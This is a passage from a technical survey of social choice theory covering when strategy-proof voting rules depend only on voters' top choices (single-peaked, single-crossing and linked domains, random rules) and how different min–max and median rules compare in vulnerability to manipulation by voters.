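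The rule is also strategy-proof. If voter 1's top is not a, she gets her top. If her top is a and voter 2 prefers b to a, she gets b, her second choice. She cannot obtain a by misreporting, since every report with a on top gives b and any other report gives the alternative at its top. Voter 2 affects the outcome only when voter 1 reports a as her top, in which case he gets whichever of a and b he prefers, and no other voter ever affects the outcome.

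With three alternatives, requiring b to be second whenever a is first excludes only the ranking acb, leaving abc, bac, bca, cab and cba. If voter 1 reports abc, the outcome is a when voter 2 reports cab and b when voter 2 reports cba. Voter 2's top is c in both cases, so the rule is not tops-only. Property T fails at the ranking cab, because only c lies above a, and connecting a to c would require the missing ranking acb.

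The same rule is tops-only on a single-peaked line when a is an endpoint and b is its neighbour. Any voter whose top is not a ranks b above a, because b lies between a and her top. So voter 2 chooses a if his top is a, and b otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ are the two peaks on a line that starts at a, the outcome is max{x₁, min{x₂, b}}, which is a min–max rule.

For three alternatives, this means that shrinking the domain can destroy the property and then restore it.

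| Admissible rankings | Is every unanimous strategy-proof rule tops-only? |
|---|---|
| all six | yes, because only dictatorial rules remain |
| all except acb | no |
| all except acb and cab | yes, because the domain is single-peaked |

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999), in *Dictatorial Domains*, showed that a domain can force dictatorship without containing all rankings. They call a domain linked if we can list the alternatives so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two earlier ones. On such a domain, every unanimous strategy-proof rule is dictatorial and therefore tops-only.

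Linked domains can violate Property T, so Zeng weakened the condition to include them. One of Zeng's examples has five alternatives and twelve rankings. The alternatives a, b, c and d are linked, and the only ranking with e on top is edabc. Property T fails because a is connected to neither e nor d, but the weaker condition holds and every unanimous strategy-proof rule for two voters is tops-only. Adding one ranking with a first and e second removes the tops-only property. Voters with a on top can now rank d and e in either order, so the rule that lets voter 2 choose between d and e whenever voter 1's top is e depends on more than the voters' top alternatives.

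The property can also fail on a single-peaked line when voters have different domains, as *On single-peaked domains and min–max rules* shows with an example. A small case has three voters and the line a, b, c:

- Voter 1 may report abc, bca or cba.
- Voter 2 may report abc, bac or cba.
- Voter 3 may report any of the four single-peaked rankings.

The rule selects voter 1's top unless voter 2's top is c. If voter 2's top is c, the rule selects c unless voter 1's top is a, in which case voter 3 chooses between a and c. This rule is unanimous, but when voters 1 and 2 have tops a and c respectively, the outcome depends on whether voter 3 reports bac or bca.

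When voter 1's top is b and the outcome is c, claiming a as her top could change the outcome to a. She has no reason to do this, because her only ranking with b on top places c above a. Voter 2 likewise has no reason to lie when his top is b and the outcome is a, because his only ranking with b on top places a above c. If both voters could report both bac and bca, one of them could manipulate the rule.

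### Any number of voters

Property T guarantees the tops-only property only for rules with two voters. Chatterji and Sen's more elaborate condition, Property T*, guarantees it for any number of voters. Chatterji and Zeng (2018), in *On Random Social Choice Functions with the Tops-only Property*, give a different pair of conditions that also works for any number of voters and does not require minimal richness.

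A domain has their Interior Property if any ranking in it can be turned into any other with the same top by swapping two adjacent alternatives at a time, without leaving the domain or changing the top. Among the eight single-peaked rankings above, we can go from bacd to bcad to bcda, and from cbad to cbda to cdba.

The Exterior Property requires that whenever two admissible rankings have different tops and both place x above y, a sequence of admissible rankings leads from one to the other. Consecutive rankings in the sequence must have the same set of k best alternatives, for some k, and this set must contain x but not y. The number k may change from step to step.

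For example, abcd and cbad both place b above d. The sequence abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad joins them, and its consecutive rankings share the sets {a, b}, {b} and {b, c} respectively, all of which contain b but not d. In general, a shortest sequence of swaps between any two of the eight rankings reverses only the pairs on which they disagree. If a swap leaves x above y, some set of best alternatives is the same before and after the swap and contains x but not y. The eight rankings therefore satisfy both conditions.

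To see why the two conditions are sufficient, suppose voter 1 swaps two adjacent alternatives, x and y, below her top. If the swap changes the outcome of a strategy-proof rule, the outcome must change from one of these two to the other, because her old and new rankings agree on every other comparison.

Now suppose the swap has no effect when voter 2 reports Q, and let Q′ be a ranking with the same k best alternatives as Q, including x but not y. Voter 2 cannot move the outcome into or out of this set by switching from Q to Q′, because he would then gain by lying under one of the two rankings. So if the swap changed the outcome from x to y when he reported Q′, it would also move the outcome out of the set when he reported Q. But the swap has no effect under Q, so it has no effect under Q′ either.

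With two voters, unanimity implies the swap has no effect when voter 2 has the same top as voter 1. The Exterior Property extends this to all voter 2's other rankings, one step at a time. The Interior Property then extends it from single swaps to any change that keeps voter 1's top. With more than two voters, Chatterji and Zeng use induction, starting from profiles in which two voters report the same ranking and so act as one.

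Their example of a domain that satisfies only the Interior Property consists of the rankings acb, bac and bca. Suppose a rule for two voters selects their shared top if they have one. Otherwise, one voter reports acb, and the rule selects whichever of a and c the other voter prefers. If the outcome is c, the voter with acb can change it only to b, which she likes less. If we replace acb with abc, she prefers b to c and can manipulate the rule by reporting b as her top. The new domain also satisfies the Exterior Property, so every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on it is tops-only.

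*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) studies a condition that is weaker than strategy-proofness because it excludes only gains from certain small misreports. Its authors could not show that this condition and unanimity imply the tops-only property on the domains they study, so they restrict their sufficiency theorem to domains where the implication holds.

### Rules that use a lottery

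Chatterji and Zeng's theorem also covers random rules, which select a lottery over the alternatives. A random rule is strategy-proof if, for every k, a voter cannot raise her chance of getting one of her k best alternatives by lying. It is tops-only if the lottery depends only on the voters' tops.

A domain can force the property for ordinary rules but not for random ones. Chatterji and Zeng give an example with 14 of the 120 rankings of five alternatives. The domain is linked, so every ordinary unanimous strategy-proof rule is dictatorial and therefore tops-only. But their random rule for two voters is not tops-only. It selects each voter's top with probability one half, except when voter 1's top is c and voter 2's top is e, in which case the probabilities depend on more than the tops.

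| Voter 1's ranking | Lottery when voter 2's top is e |
|---|---|
| cabde | a, c, d and e with probability ¼ each |
| cbaed | b and c with probability ¼ each, e with probability ½ |
| cdbae | a, c, d and e with probability ¼ each |

Suppose voter 1's true ranking is cbaed. If she reports cabde instead, her chance of getting c stays at one quarter, but her chance of getting c or b falls from one half to one quarter. Her chance of getting d, her worst alternative, rises from zero to one quarter. Chatterji and Zeng check the remaining misreports and find that none is profitable. This domain satisfies Property T, so Property T is not sufficient to force the tops-only property on random rules.

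Chatterji and Zeng also use the theorem to help identify random rules on a multidimensional grid, the setting of Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti's theorem. They show that the single-peaked domain on this grid satisfies both of their conditions, and then prove that when the grid has at least three dimensions, the efficient and strategy-proof random rules are exactly the random dictatorships, which give each voter a fixed probability of determining the outcome.

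One step of the proof uses the tops-only property to show that if two voters' tops differ in at least two dimensions, every other alternative has probability zero. For any such alternative x, there are admissible rankings with the same two tops under which both voters prefer some other alternative to x, so efficiency gives x probability zero under those rankings. Since the lottery depends only on tops, x also has probability zero under the voters' original rankings.

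### Single-crossing preferences

In some political problems, ordering the voters is easier than restricting the shape of their preferences. Suppose a moderately rich person prefers a high tax rate to a low one because it pays for more redistribution. A poorer person gains more from redistribution, so she should prefer the high rate too. A domain is single-crossing if we can order both the alternatives and the rankings so that whenever one ranking places the higher of two alternatives above the lower, every later ranking does too.

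In *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, Saporiti (2009) studies maximal single-crossing domains, to which no ranking can be added without violating the condition. One example consists of xyz, xzy, zxy and zyx. It is not single-peaked on any line, because an alternative between two others can never be ranked last, and here each of the three alternatives is last in some ranking. It is not minimally rich either, since y is never at the top. Every minimally rich single-crossing domain is single-peaked.

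Saporiti proves that every strategy-proof rule on a maximal single-crossing domain is tops-only, where a voter's top is her best alternative in the rule's range. If the rule is unanimous, her top is also her best alternative overall.

Single-crossing domains are much smaller than the full single-peaked domain. With m alternatives, a given line has 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings, while a single-crossing domain has at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1. For ten alternatives, that is 512 rankings compared with at most 46. The tops-only property therefore does not need a domain as large as the one in Weymark's proof.

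Saporiti also proves that the unanimous, anonymous and strategy-proof rules are medians with n − 1 phantoms, but each phantom must be at an alternative that is the top of some admissible ranking. For example, suppose the alternatives are ordered x, y, z, the phantoms are at y and z, and three voters have the rankings xyz, xzy and zyx, none of which has y on top. The median of the voters' tops x, x, z and the two phantoms is y, which the second voter likes least. By reporting zyx instead, she moves the median to z, her second choice.

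### A classification of domains on a line

Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, show that the fixed second choice also separates dictatorial from non-dictatorial domains. They assume that the domain contains two completely reversed rankings and that a chain joins any two alternatives, where neighbours in the chain can swap first and second place while the rest of the ranking stays the same. With one further technical condition, non-dictatorial unanimous strategy-proof rules exist exactly when some alternative has the same second choice in every ranking that puts it first.

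Chatterji and Zeng divide the non-dictatorial domains in this class into two families. They define the families using trees, but a line is enough to explain both.

The first family is semi-single-peaked. The line has a fixed threshold, and a voter's ranking must be single-peaked only between her top and the threshold. Each alternative outside that stretch must rank below the nearest point in it but can otherwise rank anywhere. For example, if the threshold is c on the line a, b, c, the admissible rankings are abc, bac, bca, cab and cba. These are the same rankings that allowed a rule to use more than tops when the second choice was fixed.

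The second family is semi-hybrid. Two thresholds divide the line into a middle section, where voters may rank the alternatives very freely, and two outer sections, where their rankings face some restrictions. Chatterji and Zeng give the example of stations on a railway that runs through a city. A metro joins all the city stations, so city residents may rank them in any order, while people in the suburbs have to enter the city through the station on their side.

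Within these families, only single-peaked and hybrid domains force every unanimous strategy-proof rule to be tops-only. In a hybrid domain, preferences are single-peaked in the outer sections and unrestricted in the middle, except that a voter with her top in an outer section must rank the nearer threshold above the rest of the middle. Chatterji and Zeng show that any domain in either family that allows more freedom than this admits a strategy-proof rule that is not tops-only.

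Relaxing single-peakedness can therefore add strategy-proof rules that use more than tops while removing rules that use only tops. On the five rankings above, selecting the highest peak is still strategy-proof, but selecting the lowest is not. If the other voters' tops are all b, a voter with the ranking cab gets b under the lowest-peak rule by telling the truth. She prefers a to b, and she can get a by claiming it as her top.

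### From a rule back to single-peaked preferences

Some authors assume that a rule with attractive properties exists and derive what this implies about the domain. *On Domains that Admit Well-Behaved Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* (Chatterji, Sanver and Sen, 2010) shows that a sufficiently rich domain must be semi-single-peaked if it admits an anonymous, unanimous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule for an even number of voters.

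Chatterji and Massó (2018), in *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness*, derive a more general form of single-peakedness without assuming that the set of alternatives is finite or that voters have no ties below their tops. They start with a two-voter rule f that has the same four properties. They write x ≽ y if the outcome is x whenever one voter's top is x and the other's is y. If the domain is rich enough relative to the rule, this relation is a partial order, and f(x, y), the outcome when the tops are x and y, is their supremum, the lowest alternative at or above both.

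Suppose one voter's top is x and the other's is y. The first voter gets sup(x, y) by telling the truth and sup(z, y) by claiming that her top is z. Strategy-proofness therefore requires that she like sup(x, y) at least as much as sup(z, y), for all y and z. Chatterji and Massó call preferences with this property semilattice single-peaked.

For example, take the median of two peaks and a phantom at 5 on the interval [0, 10]. Peaks of 2 and 4 give 4, so 4 ≽ 2. Peaks of 2 and 9 give 5, so neither 2 ≽ 9 nor 9 ≽ 2, and their supremum is 5. For a voter whose peak is 2, the condition requires that points get no better from 2 to 5 and that no point greater than 5 is better than 5. She may still prefer 9 to 7, or 0 to 1, which ordinary single-peakedness forbids.

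The result extends to any even number of voters because they can be divided into two equal groups, with all members of a group reporting the same preference. Conversely, on any semilattice single-peaked domain, the rule that selects the supremum of the voters' tops has the four properties for any number of voters.

Chatterji and Massó assume the tops-only property because they see no feasible way to derive it without knowing more about the domain. When the domain consists of the five rankings abc, bac, bca, cab and cba, a rule can be strategy-proof, unanimous and anonymous without being tops-only. One such rule for two voters selects their shared top if they have one. If their tops are a and c, it selects whichever of a and b the voter with top c prefers. In all other cases it selects b.

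A voter with top b always gets b under this rule. A voter with top a gets b if the other voter reports bac, bca or cba, but in those cases no report would give her a. A voter with top c cannot obtain c unless the other voter also has c on top, and she gets whichever of a and b she prefers when she can obtain either. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it is unanimous and anonymous. But it is not tops-only, because when one voter reports abc, the outcome is a if the other reports cab and b if the other reports cba.

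In *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (April 2026), Bhattacharya and Pramanik avoid this problem by specifying the rules in advance. They assume at least three alternatives, strict rankings, a common and minimally rich domain, and a fixed tree whose nodes are the alternatives. A tree is a network with exactly one path between any two nodes, and a leaf is a node with only one neighbour. Each leaf has an extreme rule, which selects the node closest to that leaf within the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the voters' tops. On a line, the two extreme rules select the lowest and the highest peak.

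They prove that all the extreme rules are strategy-proof exactly when every admissible ranking is single-peaked on the tree, meaning that a voter prefers b to a whenever b lies on the path from her top to a. If some ranking violates this by placing a above b, take the extreme rule for a leaf whose path to b passes through a, or for a itself if a is a leaf. When everyone else's top is b, a voter with that ranking gets b by telling the truth and a, which she prefers, by claiming a as her top. This is how the voter with the ranking cab manipulated the rule that selects the lowest peak.

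Extreme rules use only tops by definition, so the theorem requires no separate tops-only assumption. For the same reason, it does not show that other strategy-proof rules on a single-peaked domain are tops-only.

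## Peak-based rules when preferences are not single-peaked

A rule that uses only the voters' tops still gives an outcome when preferences are not single-peaked, as long as each voter has a unique best alternative, but it may no longer be strategy-proof. Suppose three voters with tops 0, 5 and 10 choose from {0, 5, 10}, and the rule selects the median top, 5. If the first voter ranks 10 above 5, she gains by reporting 10 as her top, because the median of 10, 5 and 10 is 10.

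When voters may hold any preference with a unique top, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every min–max rule, unless it is constant or dictatorial, lets some voter gain by lying at some profile. All min–max rules are strategy-proof on the single-peaked domain, so a group that suspects some preferences are not single-peaked cannot use strategy-proofness to choose among them. Several papers therefore compare how vulnerable the rules are to manipulation outside that domain.

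### Which preferences make manipulation possible

Arribillaga and Massó compare rules by the preferences with which a voter could gain by lying for at least one combination of the others' reports. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if, for every voter, its set of such preferences contains the other rule's set. Many pairs of rules cannot be ranked this way because neither set contains the other.

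For phantom medians that are not constant, the comparison depends on only four of the n + 1 phantoms. A rule is at least as manipulable as another exactly when two conditions hold:

- the interval from its lowest to its highest phantom contains the other rule's
- the interval from its second-lowest to its second-highest phantom contains the other rule's

With three voters, the plain median has phantoms at 0, 0, 10 and 10. A second rule has phantoms at 0, 5, 5 and 10. The outer interval is [0, 10] for both, but the inner interval is [0, 10] for the median and just the point 5 for the second rule, so the median is more manipulable.

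Under the median, one voter's report never limits the outcomes the other two can reach, but under the rule with two phantoms at 5, a voter who reports 2 limits them to [2, 5]. If 2 is her true top, she cannot gain by lying as long as her preference meets Chatterji and Massó's semilattice condition for a phantom at 5, which is weaker than single-peakedness. A voter whose top is 5 always gets 5 by reporting it, so she cannot gain by lying, however she ranks the other points.

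If all voters satisfy this condition, the rule with two phantoms at 5 is strategy-proof on a domain much larger than the single-peaked one. By contrast, the median is strategy-proof only if preferences are single-peaked, apart from possible ties on the same side of the top.

The rules that select the kth-lowest peak, except for the lowest and the highest, are all equally manipulable, and no phantom median is more manipulable. For an odd number of voters, they include the plain median. The target rules, which place n − 1 phantoms at a single point, have an inner interval that cannot shrink further, so no unanimous phantom median is less manipulable.

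This ordering compares the preferences at which a voter can manipulate each rule, not the profiles. Suppose two voters have their tops at 10 and a third has her top at 2.5 but prefers 7.5 to 5. With two phantoms at 5, the outcome is 5, and she can raise it to 7.5 by reporting 7.5. Under the median, the outcome is 10 whatever she reports. So only the rule with phantoms, which the ordering ranks as less manipulable, can be manipulated at this profile.

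Arribillaga and Massó extend the test to non-anonymous min–max rules. For each voter, the extended test uses the parameters of four groups (the voter alone, everyone else, all voters and the empty group) and the points at which her report can affect the outcome.

### Manipulations that a voter can recognise without knowing the other votes

A voter who doesn't know how the others will vote may not notice that she could gain by lying. In 2020, Troyan and Morrill proposed calling a profitable lie obvious if its worst possible outcome is better for her than the worst possible outcome of telling the truth, or if its best possible outcome is better for her than the best possible outcome of telling the truth. In the opening example, the first voter's lie is not obvious, because every outcome is possible under the median whether she reports 0 or 10.

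*Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) characterises the onto tops-only rules without obvious manipulations when the set of alternatives is finite and voters may hold any strict ranking. A voter can veto an alternative if one of her reports rules it out whatever the others report. Such a rule has no obvious manipulations exactly when every voter who can veto an alternative vetoes it with every report that does not rank it first.

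To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a voter can veto x, but x remains possible when she reports some other top t. If t is her true top and x is her worst alternative, reporting t could lead to x and the vetoing report could not, so the lie is obvious. The condition is also sufficient, because when it holds, the possible outcomes after any report are the alternatives she can never veto and the reported top. A lie only replaces her true top in this set with something worse.

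For a median with n − 1 phantoms on the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the condition requires the lowest phantom to be at 0 or 1 and the highest to be at 9 or 10. With three voters, the plain median and the rule with phantoms at 1 and 9 both satisfy the condition.

The rule with phantoms at 3 and 7 fails. A voter whose top is 0 and whose worst point is 1 risks getting 1 if she reports 0, because the outcome can then be anything from 0 to 7. Reporting 3 rules this out, since the outcome must then be between 3 and 7. The lowest-peak rule also fails. A voter who ranks 10 first, 0 second and 9 last can guarantee 0 by reporting 0, but risks 9 by truthfully reporting 10.

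This test partly reverses the earlier ranking. The median is among the most manipulable phantom medians, but it passes. The rule with both phantoms at 5 fails, even though no unanimous phantom median is less manipulable.

For non-dictatorial min–max rules, the corresponding condition is that each single voter has a parameter of 9 or 10 and each group of all voters but one has a parameter of 0 or 1. No rule can satisfy this with two voters, because each single voter is also the group of all voters but one.

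### How much a voter must know to lie safely

A lie that could benefit a voter may also leave her worse off. Yoshimura supposes that a voter knows some of the other reports and considers every combination of the rest possible. A lie is a safe manipulation if it never gives her a worse outcome than the truth and sometimes gives her a better one. Hartman and colleagues introduced the "RAT-degree" (for "risk-avoiding truthfulness") in 2025. A rule's RAT-degree is the smallest number of other reports a voter must know for a safe manipulation to be possible. If a rule is strategy-proof, the degree is n by definition.

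For a median with n − 1 phantoms on a finite scale, the degree is

1 + min{ℓ, r},

where ℓ is the number of phantoms at the bottom of the scale and r is the number at the top. The positions of the other phantoms don't matter.

With three voters, the median has one phantom at each end, so its degree is 2. In the opening example, the first voter can safely report 10 if she knows that the others will report 5 and 10. If she knows only one of these reports, the remaining voter might report 0, in which case reporting truthfully would give her 0, her favourite, and reporting 10 would not.

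The rule with phantoms at 3 and 7 has degree 1. Suppose a voter ranks 0 first, then the other points from 10 down to 1. She knows only that one other voter will report 6. The outcome cannot be 0, since at most two of the five numbers (three reports and two phantoms) are at 0. Reporting 10 instead of 0 never lowers the outcome, so it cannot hurt her. If the third voter reports 5, reporting 10 raises the outcome from 5 to 6, which she prefers.

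Phantoms at the ends prevent this because they make the outcome depend more on the votes a voter does not know. If she knows at most min{ℓ, r} reports, every lie is risky, because the remaining voters might report so that the truth gives her exactly her top and the lie moves the outcome away from it.

Yoshimura also proves that the degree is at most n/2, rounded up, for every anonymous and unanimous tops-only rule under which a winning alternative still wins when another voter switches to it. For an odd number of voters, the median is the only phantom median with n − 1 phantoms that reaches this bound. With five voters, the median has degree 3 and the rule that selects the second-lowest peak has degree 2. Under Arribillaga and Massó's criterion, these two rules are equally manipulable.

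Counting manipulable profiles can lead to a different choice of rule. Maus, Peters and Storcken showed in 2007 that, with at least three alternatives and more voters than alternatives, the rule that keeps a status quo unless everyone agrees has the fewest manipulable profiles among anonymous, onto, tops-only rules. But its degree is only 1, because a voter who knows that someone else will report 4 can get only 4 or the status quo, so she loses nothing by reporting 4 if she prefers it to the status quo.

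### Groups that coordinate their reports

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* extends obvious manipulation to groups whose members know one another's preferences but not the outsiders' votes. A joint misreport is obvious in either of two cases:

- Some outcome that is possible under the truth is worse for every member than every outcome that is possible under the lie.
- Some outcome that is possible under the lie is better for every member than every outcome that is possible under the truth.

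Under the median with three voters and the alternatives {0, 5, 10}, no single voter has an obvious manipulation, but a pair can have one. Suppose two voters have their tops at 0 and 10 and both rank 5 last. If they tell the truth, the third voter determines the outcome and may choose 5. If both report 0, the outcome is 0 whatever the third voter reports, and both prefer 0 to 5.

With at least three alternatives, the only onto tops-only rules that resist obvious manipulation by groups of every size are dictatorial. The proof shows that under such a rule, the voters who reported the winning alternative can together force it. Voters who prefer something else did not report the winner, so they cannot change the outcome, even as a group. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is dictatorial.

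Other rules can still protect against small groups. For a median with n − 1 phantoms on a scale from a to b, let L be the number of phantoms at or below a + 1, H the number at or above b − 1, and E the number at a or b. The largest group size at which no group has an obvious manipulation is

min{L, H, E + 1}.

The table applies this formula and Yoshimura's to five voters and the whole numbers from 0 to 10. A group size of 0 means that even a single voter has an obvious manipulation.

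| Four phantoms | Other reports needed for a safe manipulation | Largest group size without obvious manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 (median) | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 (second-lowest peak) | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 9, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (lowest peak) | 1 | 0 |

With at least four alternatives, a non-dictatorial min–max rule can protect only against groups of fewer than half the voters. The median achieves this when the number of voters is odd. With three alternatives, the limit rises to two thirds, and the median is no longer the best choice. For example, if five voters choose from {0, 5, 10}, phantoms at 0, 5, 5 and 10 protect against groups of three, while the median protects only against groups of two.

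Resistance to obvious manipulation does not imply strategy-proofness, even when all preferences are single-peaked. For example, three voters with single-peaked preferences choose from {0, 5, 10}. The rule selects 10 if all report 10, 0 if an odd number report 0, and 5 otherwise. No group has an obvious manipulation. But if two voters most prefer 0 and the third most prefers 5, the outcome is 5, and either of the first two can change it to 0 by reporting 5.

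### Robustness to what the peaks leave out

Even when all preferences are single-peaked, a group that knows only the peaks doesn't know how each voter compares points on opposite sides of their peak. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, ask which rules respect majority opinion whatever these comparisons are. They assume an odd number of voters and allow a rule to select several points.

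A rule is peak-robust if, whenever it selects a point a, it also selects every other point that would get more votes than a in a pairwise vote under some single-peaked preferences with the given peaks. Another condition, tail invariance, requires the outcome to stay the same when only the lowest and highest peaks change. It implies the tops-only property even without assuming strategy-proofness.

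Nakada and Yoshimura prove that the median is the only efficient rule that meets both conditions. Suppose the peaks are 2, 4 and 9, and a rule on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 selects both 4 and 5. The voters at 2 and 4 might both prefer 0 to 5, so the rule must also select 0. The voters at 4 and 9 might both prefer 10 to 0, so it must also select 10. But 0 and 10 lie outside the range of the peaks, so the rule is inefficient. If the lowest and highest peaks were at 0 and 10, selecting every point would be efficient, but tail invariance would require the same choice after those peaks moved inwards, when it would be inefficient.

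Under a weaker version of peak-robustness, the rule has to add x only if a majority prefers x to a under all single-peaked preferences with the given peaks. This is equivalent to selecting an interval that contains the median peak. Together with efficiency, anonymity, tail invariance and two conditions on the ends of the interval, the weaker condition characterises the quantile rules, which discard a fixed number of peaks (at least one) from each end and select everything between the lowest and highest of the rest. With peaks at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, discarding one from each end gives the interval from 2 to 7, and discarding two from each end gives 4.

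Robustness in this sense and strategy-proofness are independent. The target rule with target 6 is strategy-proof on the single-peaked domain, but when the peaks are 2, 4 and 9, it selects 6 even though two of the three voters are certain to prefer 4 to 6.

Conversely, Nakada and Yoshimura point out that with an even number of voters, a rule that switches between the two middle peaks can be robust without being strategy-proof. For example, suppose a rule for four voters selects the higher middle peak if the two middle peaks are at most 2 apart, and the lower one otherwise. With peaks at 2, 4, 7 and 9, the outcome is 4, but the voter at 7 can get 6 by reporting a peak of 6.
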